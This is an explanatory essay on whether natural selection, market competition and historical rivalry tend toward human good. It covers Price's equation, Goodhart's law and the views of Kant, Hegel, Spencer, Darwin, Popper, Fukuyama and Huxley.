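# Do natural selection, markets and history tend toward what is good for humans?

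## What is being asked of selection, markets and history

Natural selection, market competition and the rivalry of states and ideas all sort winners from losers, and nobody chooses the overall result. Philosophers, biologists and economists have long disagreed about whether the results tend to be good for people. The German philosophers Immanuel Kant and G. W. F. Hegel, the Victorian evolutionist Herbert Spencer and the economist Friedrich Hayek all expected conflict or competition to work out well, but for different reasons. Others, from the biologist T. H. Huxley in the 1890s to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in this century, have held that these processes do not tend toward human good, or will eventually destroy it.

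Much of the disagreement is about what each of these processes increases, and how closely it corresponds to anything people have reason to want. Clarifying this takes a few definitions and a little algebra.

### Variation, inheritance and differential success

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. A population will change as long as all three hold. Lewontin stressed that the principles require neither genetic inheritance nor scarcity. Inheritance can be cultural, and two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

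A selection process is any process in which variants pass on their traits and become more or less common according to some measure of success. A variant's fitness is the rate at which it leaves copies or successors, relative to its rivals.

Firms fit this pattern loosely. *Towards a universal theory of competition and selection* (Fog, 2009) describes how firms copy a rival that has found a successful product or strategy, while unsuccessful firms perish or change course. The variation is in products and ways of working, the inheritance is imitation and the persistence of a firm's own habits, and the measure of success is profit. Genes pass only from parent to child, but rules and ideas can pass between any two people, so a belief can spread through a population within one lifetime. Its success depends on its appeal or on the power of the group that holds it.

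Fog's example for states is a country that captures uninhabited land from a neighbour. The country's institutions then cover more territory, although nobody has changed their mind or copied anything. The population geneticist George Price had already defined selection broadly enough to include this case. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written in about 1971 and published after his death, counts as selection any process after which the amounts of things bear a non-random relation to some property they had beforehand. Its examples include the rise of Rome and Muscovy, the fortunes of firms, and the testing of rival scientific hypotheses. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, by the economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), uses that definition to separate subset selection, which only thins out what already exists (as in a wave of bankruptcies), from generative selection, which produces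 new copies.

Reproductive success, profit, and a group's power or appeal do not measure how well people's lives go. Even within one kind of competition, the effect on people depends largely on what success requires. Fog notes that countries competing for businesses may cut corporate taxes, worker protection and safety standards, often called a race to the bottom. Other countries compete for educated workers by offering good welfare. Both are competition between governments, but they have opposite effects on residents' lives.

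### How shares change

The basic equation of selection is short:

new share = old share × own fitness ÷ average fitness

Suppose two types start out equally common, one with fitness 1.0 and the other with fitness 1.1. The average fitness is 1.05, so after one round the less fit type's share is 0.5 × 1.0 ÷ 1.05, or 47.6%. Its share falls to 27.8% after 10 rounds and to about 0.84%, roughly one individual in 118, after 50. If fitness is the number of copies each individual leaves per round, there are still as many of the less fit type as at the start, and its share has fallen only because the other type grew by 10% each round.

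This is why both camps care about small differences. A slight disadvantage from kindness or leisure is enough for the pessimist's argument, and a slight advantage from honest dealing is enough for the optimist's, but in both cases the difference has to last. The example holds fitness constant for 50 rounds, whereas Lewontin thought that selection commonly, and perhaps usually, depends on the make-up of the population. A type that does well while rare may then do badly once it is common.

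Price also found an equation for the average of any trait that one can put a number on. In the notation of the biologist Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait, z̄ is its average, w is fitness scaled to average 1, and Δz is the change in the trait from parent to offspring. The change in the average trait equals the covariance of fitness and the trait (how far the two rise and fall together) plus the average change from parent to offspring, weighting each parent by its fitness. Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

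The two types above illustrate both terms. If the faster type scores 1 and the slower type 0, the average trait equals the faster type's share, which begins at 0.5. The covariance in the first round is about 0.024, so with perfect copying the average rises to 0.524. If 5% of the faster type's copies come out slow instead, the transmission term is about −0.026, and the faster type loses ground even though selection favours it as strongly as before. People copy institutions and ideas far less exactly than cells copy genes, so the transmission term ought to matter more in history than in biology.

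The equation predicts nothing by itself, because it follows from the definitions of its symbols. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that somebody learning the game does need to know this. The equation is useful in the same modest way for the dispute about human good, because it makes clear what it means to claim that selection is beneficial.

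### Selecting for one thing and getting another

Selection makes firms, customs or types of person better for humans on average only to the extent that the variants that succeed by the process's own measure also tend to be better for people. Price illustrated this with a prospector who picks rock samples by their visible gold. If silver tends to occur with gold in that mineral, the samples will also be rich in silver, even though the prospector wasn't looking for it. Optimists about markets hold, in effect, that profit and human welfare go together in the same way.

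Associations of this kind can fail under pressure, as dairy farming shows. *A 660-Kb Deletion with Antagonistic Effects on Fertility and Milk Production* (Kadri, Sahana and colleagues, 2014) reports that average milk yield per lactation in US Holstein cows rose from about 6,300 kg in 1960 to about 11,800 kg in 2000, with more than half of the gain genetic. Fertility fell over roughly the same period. The share of first inseminations that led to pregnancy reportedly dropped from 62% in 1972 to 34% in 1996. The usual explanation is that a cow at peak production uses more energy than she takes in. Kadri and colleagues found another cause in Nordic Red breeds, a missing stretch of DNA that kills any embryo inheriting it from both parents. Depending on the country, between 13% and 32% of the animals carried one copy. The deletion seems to have stayed so common because carriers give more milk.

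According to *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds*, pregnancy rates in dairy cattle have risen since 2000, after breeders began to select for reproduction and health as well as milk, and with help from better herd management. The breeders could notice the problem and change what they selected for. Natural selection has nobody in that position, and people disagree about whether a market or a system of states does.

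Economists call the general phenomenon Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the more familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways that selecting on a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it, and credits the list to David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional form, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the top scorers owe part of their score to luck or error. In the extremal form, the two diverge only at extreme values, and mild selection may give no warning. In the causal form, someone raises a measure that never produced the goal. In the adversarial form, competitors game the measure.

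El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, wrote the measure M as the true goal G plus a discrepancy, and worked out what happens to G among the options that score highest on M. The answer depends on how often extreme discrepancies occur. When goal and discrepancy both follow a normal distribution, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers fades, but extremely slowly. When very large discrepancies are much more common than very large values of the goal, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a large error than from a very good option. The correlation among top scorers can then turn negative, so that pushing M higher makes G worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, and use "weak" for cases where further selection is merely useless. Their rough rule for the strong form is that, with a correlation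 of 0.9 between measure and goal, keeping fewer than the top 49% of options can already be counterproductive, and keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that G can keep rising without limit as M rises, even while the correlation between G and M among the top scorers falls to zero. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. It occurs when the goal and the discrepancy are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. If the two are also independent and the goal has four times the variance of the discrepancy, about four fifths of every further gain in M is a gain in G. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large discrepancies go with low values of the goal, and there selecting for higher M drives G down to its minimum.

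So strong selection can separate X from Y, but it does not necessarily do so. The theorems concern picking the best from a fixed pool of options, which is simpler than evolution or a market, where new variants keep arriving. They also don't show whether a particular pair, such as profit and welfare, is benign or dangerous. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring such distributions in real applications as future work.

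### What counts as good for humans

Human goods are whatever makes human lives go well, and philosophers commonly sort accounts of them into three groups. In the first, a life goes well when the person's experience is good, meaning happiness, enjoyment and freedom from suffering. In the second, it goes well when the person gets what they want. The third group consists of objective list accounts, in which things such as love, knowledge and freedom improve a life even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them.

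The answer depends on which standard of good is used. A gambling machine that people keep choosing to play satisfies at least a momentary want, but may leave them miserable. A contented population that knows almost nothing does well by the standard of experience, but poorly by most lists of what makes a life good. The answer also depends on whether total or average welfare matters, since a process that multiplies people while making each of them poorer might raise the total and lower the average.

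The biologist McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, thinks people agree about what is good more than the variety of cultures suggests. Following the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, he grounds value in sentiments that humans broadly share, such as their responses to loyalty and cheating. On his view, people differ mostly in how they interpret a situation. They are therefore most likely to agree on fairly abstract goods, so health is a more promising standard than income. McShea admits that this makes values relative to a species. If black widow spiders could talk, they would disagree with humans about how to treat a mate, and he sees no principled way to settle the disagreement.

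Once the process has had time to change the beings who do the judging, one has to decide whether to judge distant successors by present human values or by their own. One reason to use theirs is that people of a thousand years ago would have condemned much of modern life, and few of their descendants regard that as decisive. But a lineage that hated its own way of life would probably leave fewer successors than one that approved of it. The eventual winners are therefore likely to approve of themselves whatever they are like, which makes their approval weak evidence that anything has gone well. A compromise is to count the new values as an improvement only where present people would come to accept them after careful thought, although it is hard to know what they would accept.

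Whichever standard a writer picks, it has to stay the same throughout the argument. McShea warns against first citing population growth as proof of human success and later citing population control as further proof. Doing so changes the standard from what the evolutionary process promotes to what people like.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Writers on progress often move between these without saying so:

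- Things have improved.
- Things tend to improve.
- Things must improve.
- Whatever wins is good by definition.

Things could have improved for reasons that have little to do with selection, such as luck or deliberate reform. The claim that they tend to improve is about the mechanism, and means that what succeeds is usually good for humans across a wide range of conditions. A record of improvement is some evidence for this, but trends can differ with the period and the group examined. McShea gives the example of complexity, where the maximum number of cell types has risen over the history of animals as a whole, while the number of skull bones has fallen among vertebrates.

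The claim that selection, markets or history must make things better for humans is much stronger than the claim that they tend to, because it rules out any conditions under which they would fail to do so. One clear case of lasting decline would refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one.

"Whatever wins is good by definition" is a different sort of statement, because no course of events could count against it. If cruel societies displaced gentle ones everywhere, cruelty would be good by this definition. Observation cannot support the statement either, because checking whether the winners are good requires a standard of goodness other than winning, which the definition rules out. McShea asks his readers to imagine a species that expands by squandering resources and destroying its competitors. Most people would hesitate to call that a success, which suggests that they already had another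 standard in mind.

Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that no conclusion about what ought to be follows logically from premises that only describe what is. The argument "This type of society outlasted its rivals, so it is better" therefore needs a further premise, that outlasting one's rivals makes a society better, which is itself a value judgement. The philosopher G. E. Moore made a related criticism of Spencer in 1903. Someone may still hold that winning is what matters, but they must then defend it as a moral view against people who care about suffering or freedom, and the fossil record and the history of prices will not settle that argument. Not every philosopher accepts this gap between "is" and "ought", but McShea argues that even if nature did turn out to have values, logic would not oblige humans to share them.

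The gap does not support pessimism either. Natural selection's lack of aims does not make its products bad for people, just as winning does not make its winners good. McShea expects that evolutionary processes may sometimes favour human happiness but "need not always, or even usually".

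## History and evolution as progress, from Kant and Hegel to Spencer

The best-known optimists about history described processes that were supposed to turn conflict and hardship into something valuable, and they said what that was. They did not simply declare that winners deserve to win. Some made much stronger claims than others, and most promised less happiness than the word "optimist" suggests.

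### Kant: rivalry as a school for law

Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) starts from the annual tables of births, deaths and marriages. Nobody can predict when a particular couple will marry, yet the yearly figures for a large country follow stable laws. Kant wondered whether history might also be regular over many generations, even though individual people seemed to him mostly foolish, vain and destructive.

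The regularity Kant proposed comes from what he called "unsocial sociability". People want company, because they can become more in society than they could alone, but each also wants everything to go his own way and expects the others to resist. They can neither tolerate their neighbours nor leave them, so they compete for rank out of vanity, greed and lust for power. In doing so, they overcome their laziness and develop talents they would otherwise never have used. Kant thought that without this rivalry people would live like the shepherds of Arcadia in classical poetry, affectionate and contented but worth little more than their sheep. He compared people in society to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because each has to reach past the others for light, while a tree standing alone spreads its branches at random and grows crooked.

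Human rivals can also kill each other, so the competition does good only within limits. Kant thought people accept a common law only after they have suffered the dangers of living together in unrestrained freedom. Once the law confines their passions, the same passions become useful. Kant saw a difficulty, however, because everyone needs a master to stop him exempting himself from the law, and the master is also human and needs a master too. He concluded that the "crooked wood" of human nature makes a perfect solution impossible, and that even a tolerable one would come late, after many failures.

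He then applied the same reasoning to states. They waste their strength on wars, armaments and debt, until exhaustion drives them to do what reason could have told them at the start, which is to join a league whose united power protects even its smallest member. Before that happens, rivalry already puts some pressure on rulers to behave better. A state that neglects its culture loses influence to its neighbours, and one that stops its citizens from pursuing their own welfare damages its commerce, and so its power abroad. A ruler who cares only about power therefore has a reason to leave his subjects fairly free. (Adam Smith had described a similar unintended benefit eight years earlier, in the merchant whom an "invisible hand" leads to serve the public.)

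The claim about commerce resembles a selection argument and is the easiest part of the essay to test against evidence. The inference from persons to states is weaker, because a person without the protection of law is vulnerable to almost anyone, while a large state can survive among lawless neighbours for centuries. Exhaustion from war may also lead to a truce or to the winner's empire instead of a league of states. The League of Nations and the United Nations followed the two world wars, much as Kant would have expected, but neither has had the united power over its members that he described.

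Kant admitted that the process might fail. States might reach a lasting order by luck, nature might lead them there in a regular way, or nothing sensible might come of it and discord might destroy civilisation. He preferred to think that nature leads them. Every organ of an animal seemed to have a purpose, so he asked whether it was reasonable to find purpose in the parts of nature and deny it to the whole. Darwin's theory later removed most of this argument's force, because it explains how organs come to suit their uses without anyone intending it.

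Kant did not claim to have proved that history was progressing toward a goal. He thought that experience revealed "something, but very little" of history's path, and he compared tracing it to working out the sun's course among the stars from the observations available in his day. According to *Kant's Fourth Proposition* (2009), an "idea" in Kant's technical sense is a concept that reason supplies to guide an inquiry and make it systematic. Kant offered historians such a guide, along with a "consoling view of the future", and hoped that people who believed in the goal would help bring it about.

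Kant, however, found it strange that earlier generations should labour on a building that only the last will live in. He wrote that nature seems not to have cared whether people live well, only whether they make themselves worthy of living well. He thought Rousseau was "not far wrong" to prefer the life of savages as long as states had not accepted a common law. VoegelinView's *Kant's Teaching of Historical Progress and Its Cosmopolitan Goal* quotes a passage from his work on education in which he wanted children to learn to rejoice at the world's progress even when it brought no advantage to them or their country. Someone who judges history by experienced happiness could accept Kant's whole theory and still think that history has been bad for most people.

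### Hegel: freedom at the expense of happiness

Hegel claimed much more in *Philosophy of History*, a course of lectures from the 1820s. He held that reason governs the world. He thought that people mostly serve reason without knowing it, as the planets follow rational laws without knowing them, and he did not mean that a conscious mind arranges each event. He used the word Spirit for what develops through history, roughly the mind as it exists in individuals, peoples and their institutions. He held that the essence of Spirit is freedom, as the essence of matter is gravity, and that a being is free when its existence depends only on itself. He defined world history as progress in the "consciousness of Freedom" because he thought people have to know that they are free before they can become free in fact.

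Hegel divided this progress into three stages. In his account, people in the ancient East knew only that one person was free, and even that person, the despot, was not truly free, because his freedom was mere caprice. The Greeks and Romans knew that some people are free, but they kept slaves, and even Plato and Aristotle did not recognise that all people are free. The Germanic peoples of Christian Europe were the first to understand that human beings as such are free. Slavery nevertheless survived the arrival of Christianity, and Hegel regarded the long work of building the principle into laws and constitutions as the real content of history. His description of Asia is crude, and several Christian states still permitted slavery in their colonies when he gave the lectures. But his scheme does let us judge any period by how many people it recognised as free and how far its institutions respected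 their freedom.

Hegel thought that history moves from one stage to the next through the actions of people who want something else. He held that nothing great happens without passion, and he used the building of a house to show how selfish passions could produce order. The builder uses fire to melt the iron, wind to fan the fire and water to turn the wheels, yet the finished house keeps out wind and rain and, if it is well built, resists fire. In a similar way, human passions build up a society whose law and order then restrain them. Julius Caesar fought to protect his own position, honour and safety, but his victory made him sole ruler of Rome, which Hegel considered a necessary step in world history. Hegel called this the "cunning of reason". People driven by their passions fight and suffer losses, while the general idea they serve stays in the background, unharmed.

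Hegel's account of the passions does not explain why their side effects should favour freedom over despotism. Caesar's victory replaced a republic, in which some men shared power, with the rule of one, and a reader less confident than Hegel might call that a step backwards. Unintended results can also be purely destructive, as in another of his own examples, where a man sets fire to an enemy's house in revenge and burns down the neighbours' houses as well. Hegel was sure that such results add up to freedom because he held that reason governs the world. He called this a hypothesis in the study of history but believed that philosophy had already proved it. Kant had offered historians the idea of a purpose in history as a guide, while Hegel told his students that he knew the result because he had "traversed the entire field".

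Hegel openly acknowledged that progress involved suffering. He called history a "slaughter-bench" where wise government, private virtue and the happiness of whole peoples have been sacrificed. "The History of the World is not the theatre of happiness," he said, and periods of happiness are its blank pages, because nothing in them is in conflict. Even the great men who carry history forward do not find happiness. Alexander died young, Caesar's enemies murdered him, and Napoleon ended his life on St Helena.

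Hegel denied that people are merely tools of history. He argued that their morality and religion have a value of their own, and that they share in the aim that history is realising. This gives each person a certain dignity, but it doesn't make up for anyone's losses. The labour of a slave in a Greek silver mine helped to produce a freedom that he never had and that other people now enjoy. On an objective list of goods that includes freedom, a modern citizen may well be better off than that slave, but this doesn't settle whether later gains can justify earlier losses. Hegel had little patience with that question. He held that the good or bad fortune of particular individuals is no essential part of the rational order, and that finding fault is easy. He also said that the real world is as it ought to be, and that whatever does not accord with the plan is "worthless existence". If a reader accepts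 that last remark, no setback can count against the theory, and whatever wins comes close to being good by definition.

Hegel's most hostile contemporary was Arthur Schopenhauer, the German philosopher of pessimism. Dienstag's *Schopenhauer vs Hegel* describes how Schopenhauer came to lecture in Berlin in 1820 and asked for the same hour as Hegel. Schopenhauer gave his fullest reply in *On History*, a chapter he added to his main work in 1844, where he denied that history could be a science. He argued that a science brings particular facts under general concepts, and so can be applied to cases not yet observed, while history has no such system and can only move from one fact to the next. He thought the chapters of a nation's history differ only in their names and dates, and that the same human striving and suffering recur in all of them. He added that only individuals are real, and that the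 life of a "people" is an abstraction.

Schopenhauer's last point is his best one against Hegel, because pleasure and pain occur in individual lives, and a nation's rise does not make up for the pain unless somebody lives better. His claim that nothing essential changes is much harder to defend. If history yields no general truths, one can't learn from it that everything stays the same or that everything improves. He drew the claim instead from his metaphysics, in which a blind and unchanging will underlies everything. The abolition of slavery is also evidence against the claim, because legal protection from being sold is an essential change in a person's life.

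### Spencer: the evanescence of evil

Hegel thought nature could not progress, because natural changes only repeat themselves and anything new arises only in Spirit. In *Social Statics* (1851), published eight years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, Spencer took the opposite view and treated civilisation as a natural development, like the growth of an embryo or the opening of a flower. He thought past improvement made further progress only a "plausible speculation", so he rested his case on a law of life, which would make it certain.

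He set out the steps in a chapter called "The Evanescence of Evil", and invited anyone who disagreed to point out the error. In condensed form, with "evil" where his list has "imperfection", they run as follows:

1. All evil is a misfit between the constitution of a living thing and the conditions it lives in.
2. A misfit means that some faculty is either stronger or weaker than the conditions require.
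3. A faculty that the conditions leave idle shrinks, and one on which they make heavy demands grows.
4. This shrinking and growing continues for as long as the misfit does.
5. Every misfit must therefore disappear in the end, and all evil with it.

Spencer applied this argument to human beings. He held that our ancestors lived a predatory life, which required them to sacrifice others to themselves, while social life requires people whose desires leave others equally able to satisfy theirs. He thought crime, dishonest trade and war were left over from the earlier way of life and would fade as people adapted. As examples of adaptation, he gave the blacksmith's thick arm, the clerk's quick hand, and greyhounds that were short of breath when they first arrived on the high plateaus of the Andes but acquired better lungs over the generations. He wrote that the ideal man's eventual arrival is as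 certain as the death of all men.

The first problem is that Spencer defines evil as a misfit between people and their conditions. One of his examples is a mother mourning her dead child. That misfit would disappear if children stopped dying, but also if mothers stopped grieving. To prove how adaptable the body is, he cites the drunkard who needs more and more spirits to get drunk. A population perfectly adapted to servitude would contain no evil on this definition, although most people would think something had gone badly wrong. Adaptation improves lives only where the conditions are worth adapting to, and for a social animal those conditions consist largely of other people. A person may do best by being honest among honest neighbours and by cheating among cheats, so both communities can be well adapted. Spencer assumed that social life rewards restraint.

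Step 3 causes a different problem. Exercise does enlarge an individual's muscles, but for human nature to change in this way, the blacksmith's children have to inherit the arm. Biologists call this the inheritance of acquired characters, or Lamarckian inheritance, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. In terms of Price's equation, Spencer's list puts the whole weight of progress on the transmission term, the change between parent and offspring, and none on selection. (Elsewhere in the same book he did welcome the weeding out of the weak, and in 1864 he coined the phrase "survival of the fittest".)

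The German biologist August Weismann attacked Lamarckian inheritance in the 1880s. He argued that egg and sperm cells descend from a separate line of cells, which a parent's exercise and habits do not alter. He also cut off the tails of mice for five generations and found no shortened tail among 901 young. This famous experiment is not very good evidence against Spencer, because it tested the effects of injury and his claim was about use and disuse. Worker ants are better evidence because they are sterile and cannot pass on anything they acquire, yet they have evolved highly specialised bodies, which selection among their fertile relatives can explain. Spencer replied in 1893 that without the inheritance of acquired characters there could have been no evolution.

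Genetics later undermined Spencer's belief that children inherit traits their parents acquired. Some effects of a parent's surroundings reach the offspring through chemical marks on DNA, but nobody has found a general mechanism by which practising a skill or a virtue gives one's children more of it.

Spencer's defenders can appeal to culture, where something like Lamarckian inheritance does occur. Children learn what their parents discovered, so a society can become gentler without any change in its genes. But children learn cruelty and prejudice in the same way, and a generation that isn't taught can lose what its grandparents knew. When the argument rests on culture, it may still support a hope of progress, but it no longer shows that progress is certain.

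Spencer also attached a condition to his conclusion, that "the constitution of things remains the same", and he came to see how much this left open. In *Social Statics, Abridged and Revised*, which he prepared in 1890 and published in 1892, he inserted "[? Diminution]" after "Evanescence" in the chapter's title and added a note. He now wrote that some peoples live in places so bad that no amount of adaptation will give them satisfactory lives, and that changes of climate and land will force migrations, each of which means adapting again. He also argued that because misfit drives adaptation, progress must slow as the misfit shrinks, so perfect adaptation would take infinite time. He described the chapter as otherwise unaltered except for small verbal improvements, but the list of steps and the comparison with the certainty of death are also gone.

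A little arithmetic makes these admissions clearer. If each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap between people and their conditions, about 35% of the gap is left after 10 generations and about 0.5% after 50, so the young Spencer would have been nearly right. But if the conditions also move away by one unit in every generation, the gap settles at ten units, where the tenth that people close equals the unit they lose. The faster conditions change, the larger the permanent gap, and people who keep inventing new ways to live change their own conditions very fast.

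None of the note's three qualifications concerns inheritance, which Spencer never gave up, or the definition of evil. Critics such as Huxley and Moore concentrated on the ethics he drew from evolution.

### Darwin on progress toward perfection

Darwin sounded like Spencer near the end of the *Origin*, where he reasoned that since natural selection works only for the good of each being, "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress ...". These words are the same in all six editions, from 1859 to 1872, according to the comparison at Darwin Online. A few lines later, Darwin traced the higher animals back to "the war of nature, from famine and death", so he too thought that something admirable came from a great many deaths.

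Darwin's theory supports less than his sentence about the "good of each being" seems to imply. An earlier passage, quoted in Darwin Online's *Darwin's Origin of species, first edition (1859)*, describes selection as working at the improvement of each organism "in relation to its organic and inorganic conditions of life". Perfection in this sense is relative to those conditions, so a tapeworm that has lost its gut because it can absorb food from its host has improved. The "good of each being" also means the good of the creature that has the trait. Darwin said that a structure formed only to benefit another species would destroy his theory, so the theory gives no reason to expect other species to evolve to suit humans.

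In December 1872, the year of the last edition with the remark about perfection, Darwin wrote to the American palaeontologist Alpheus Hyatt that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists". He also complained that writers seldom define what they mean by progressive development. His denial is compatible with the remark about perfection if competition often produces advances but organisms have no inner drive toward them. Scholars disagree about how completely Darwin broke with the idea of purpose in nature. Richards (2009), in *Darwin's Place in the History of Thought*, argues from the language of the notebooks and the *Origin* that he did not break with it as completely as modern biologists have, contrary to the usual reading.

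Darwin also counted use and disuse among the causes of variation, so he shared some of Spencer's mistake. The mistake did much less damage to Darwin's theory, because selection works on heritable differences whatever their cause. Spencer's theory depended on the differences being improvements when they arose.

### Popper: trends are not laws

The philosopher of science Karl Popper raised a more general objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" to mean the belief that the social sciences can discover laws of historical development and use them to predict the future. His main argument was that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, since anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course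 of history.

Popper also distinguished laws, which hold wherever their conditions are met, from trends, which occur at a particular time and place and continue only while the conditions behind them last. He remarked that a trend such as population growth may persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The development of life, or of human society, is also a single process, and watching one process does not test a general law about all such processes. Someone who had seen only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not predict that it would become a butterfly. This undermines Spencer's comparison with the embryo, because people know how an embryo will develop from having seen many others, but they have seen only one human history.

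The argument about knowledge is strong against anyone who claims to know where history will end. It does not rule out conditional claims, nor did Popper think it did. For example, "States that protect commerce tend to outlast states that do not" is a prediction about many cases and could turn out to be false. Kant's remark about commerce and power is of this kind. Spencer did part of what Popper asks for by naming a law and at least one of the conditions under which it was supposed to bring about progress. His law turned out to be wrong, but it could at least be tested, whereas no event could have refuted Hegel's theory.

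Popper's treatment of Hegel is less reliable. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he presented Hegel as an apologist for the Prussian state and a forerunner of totalitarianism. The philosopher Walter Kaufmann argued in 1951 that Popper had joined together quotations taken out of context. Popper's objection about prediction doesn't depend on which of them was right about Hegel.

### Fukuyama's revival of Hegel

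By the middle of the twentieth century, after two world wars, few Western thinkers apart from Marxists defended the idea that history has a direction. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama revived it in 1989 with an article called "The End of History?", which he expanded into *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). By the end of history he meant the last stage in the development of ideas about government, not an end to events. He argued that liberal democracy, combined with a market economy, might be that stage, because its rivals had lost their claim to be a better way of organising a modern society.

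Fukuyama's mechanism, unlike Hegel's, does not depend on a world Spirit. One of its two parts is natural science, which gives history a direction because scientific knowledge accumulates. A state that fails to master modern technology risks defeat by one that has, which is why rulers in Japan and the Ottoman Empire reformed their countries in the nineteenth century. Technology also makes continuous economic growth possible, and societies that want growth come to resemble one another, with cities, schools, bureaucracies and markets. This adds industry to Kant's rivalry of states, and Fukuyama explicitly took up Kant's essay. But he thought that science explained only capitalism, not democracy, because authoritarian governments had industrialised very successfully.

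Fukuyama explained the step from capitalism to democracy by the desire for recognition, an idea he took from Hegel by way of Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who had lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. People want others to acknowledge their worth, and will sometimes risk their lives for it. In the story that Kojève made famous, two men fight for prestige until one gives in and becomes the other's slave. Neither is satisfied, because the slave gets no recognition and the master gets it only from someone whose opinion he despises. Fukuyama argued that only a society in which all citizens recognise one another as equals can satisfy everyone, and that liberal democracy does this by granting equal rights. He considered this result good because it satisfies a permanent human want, so his account gives living individuals a larger share in the good that history produces than Hegel's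 did.

Fukuyama had doubts from the start, because some people want recognition as superiors rather than equals, and a society that offers only comfort and equal status may bore them. The "last man" of his title is Friedrich Nietzsche's name for a contented creature with nothing left to strive for. Fukuyama suspected that people who could no longer fight for a just cause might fight against one for the sake of the struggle. Kant had similarly worried that under a lasting peace the vitality of mankind might "fall asleep".

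Critics attacked both Fukuyama's forecast and its logic. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1993 that the main conflicts of the future would be between civilisations, and that countries could modernise without becoming Western. In the same year the French philosopher Jacques Derrida accused Fukuyama of counting the fall of communism as evidence for his theory while dismissing wars, famines and tyrannies on the grounds that the theory concerned an ideal. The charge is partly fair. The existence of many bad governments need not refute a claim about the best available ideal, but then the collapse of some of them is only weak evidence for it.

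China has become the most important test. It has grown rich and technically advanced under one party, as the scientific half of the mechanism allows, without the move to democracy that the desire for recognition was supposed to produce. Democracies elsewhere have also lost ground since about 2006, which the political scientist Larry Diamond calls a "democratic recession". Fukuyama has conceded part of this. *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) describes how established democracies can deteriorate, notably the United States. In *Identity* (2018) he argued that existing democracies had not fully satisfied the demand for recognition, which was now fuelling nationalism and the resentments of groups who feel looked down on. But in an October 2022 essay he still maintained that no rival system was better, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's zero-Covid policy as typical blunders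 of governments in which one man decides. He added that liberal democracy would not recover unless people were willing to struggle for it, which makes the process less automatic than the title of his book suggested.

The objection Fukuyama took most seriously followed from his own premises. In 1999, ten years after the article, he wrote that history could not end while natural science continued, and he developed the point in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). His theory assumes that people want recognition and that human nature stays roughly constant. Biotechnology might make it possible to change human nature, and the resulting people might no longer want what liberal democracy provides.

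## Evolution as indifferent to human good, from Huxley onward

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Spencer's best-known opponent, was as committed to evolution as Spencer was and had defended Darwin in public for more than thirty years. He had also disagreed in print since 1871 with Spencer's use of nature as a model for society, according to Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden*. In May 1893 he gave the Romanes Lecture at Oxford, "Evolution and Ethics", in which he argued that natural selection offers no guidance on how to live and that societies improve morally only by working against it. The philosopher Andrew Seth remarked in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893) that, coming from Huxley, this sounded something like a recantation. Huxley explained his position at greater length in the "Prolegomena" to *Evolution and Ethics* (1894).

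### A garden kept against the wild

Huxley called the whole course of natural change the "cosmic process". Among living things, its main feature is the struggle for existence. Plants and animals produce more young than the food supply can support, and those best adapted to current conditions survive. The "Prolegomena" illustrates this with the land around his house in Sussex, where grasses, weeds and gorse had competed for thin soil for thousands of years. Three or four years earlier, people had walled off one patch and replaced the native plants with a garden of imported trees, vegetables and flowers. If the gardener stopped work, the wall would decay, animals would trample the beds, and weeds would soon choke the remaining garden plants.

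A gardener gives plants the conditions they need, whereas wild plants have to survive in the conditions they find. He also ends the struggle between them by limiting their numbers and giving each one enough space and food. Plants can still improve, because the gardener keeps the varieties he likes and destroys the others, which is how wild kale became cabbage. Huxley complained that people often forgot that the struggle for existence is only one way of selecting, and that a gardener can select for usefulness or beauty instead.

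Human society has its own version of gardening, which Huxley called the "ethical process". It begins with the affection between parents and children and with people's tendency to pick up each other's feelings. People learn to judge their own acts as their neighbours would, and this habit becomes conscience. Law and custom then restrain the cunning and ferocity that helped our ancestors survive. Huxley said in the lecture that the process aims more at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive" than at the survival of the fittest.

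Huxley thought that people who looked to evolution for moral guidance had overlooked that our immoral feelings evolved as well as our moral ones, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Knowing how both kinds of feeling arose gives us no new reason to prefer one to the other. He also blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest" for the confusion, because "fittest" sounds like "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions, and if the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley concluded that a society makes ethical progress by combating the cosmic process, not by imitating it or running away from it.

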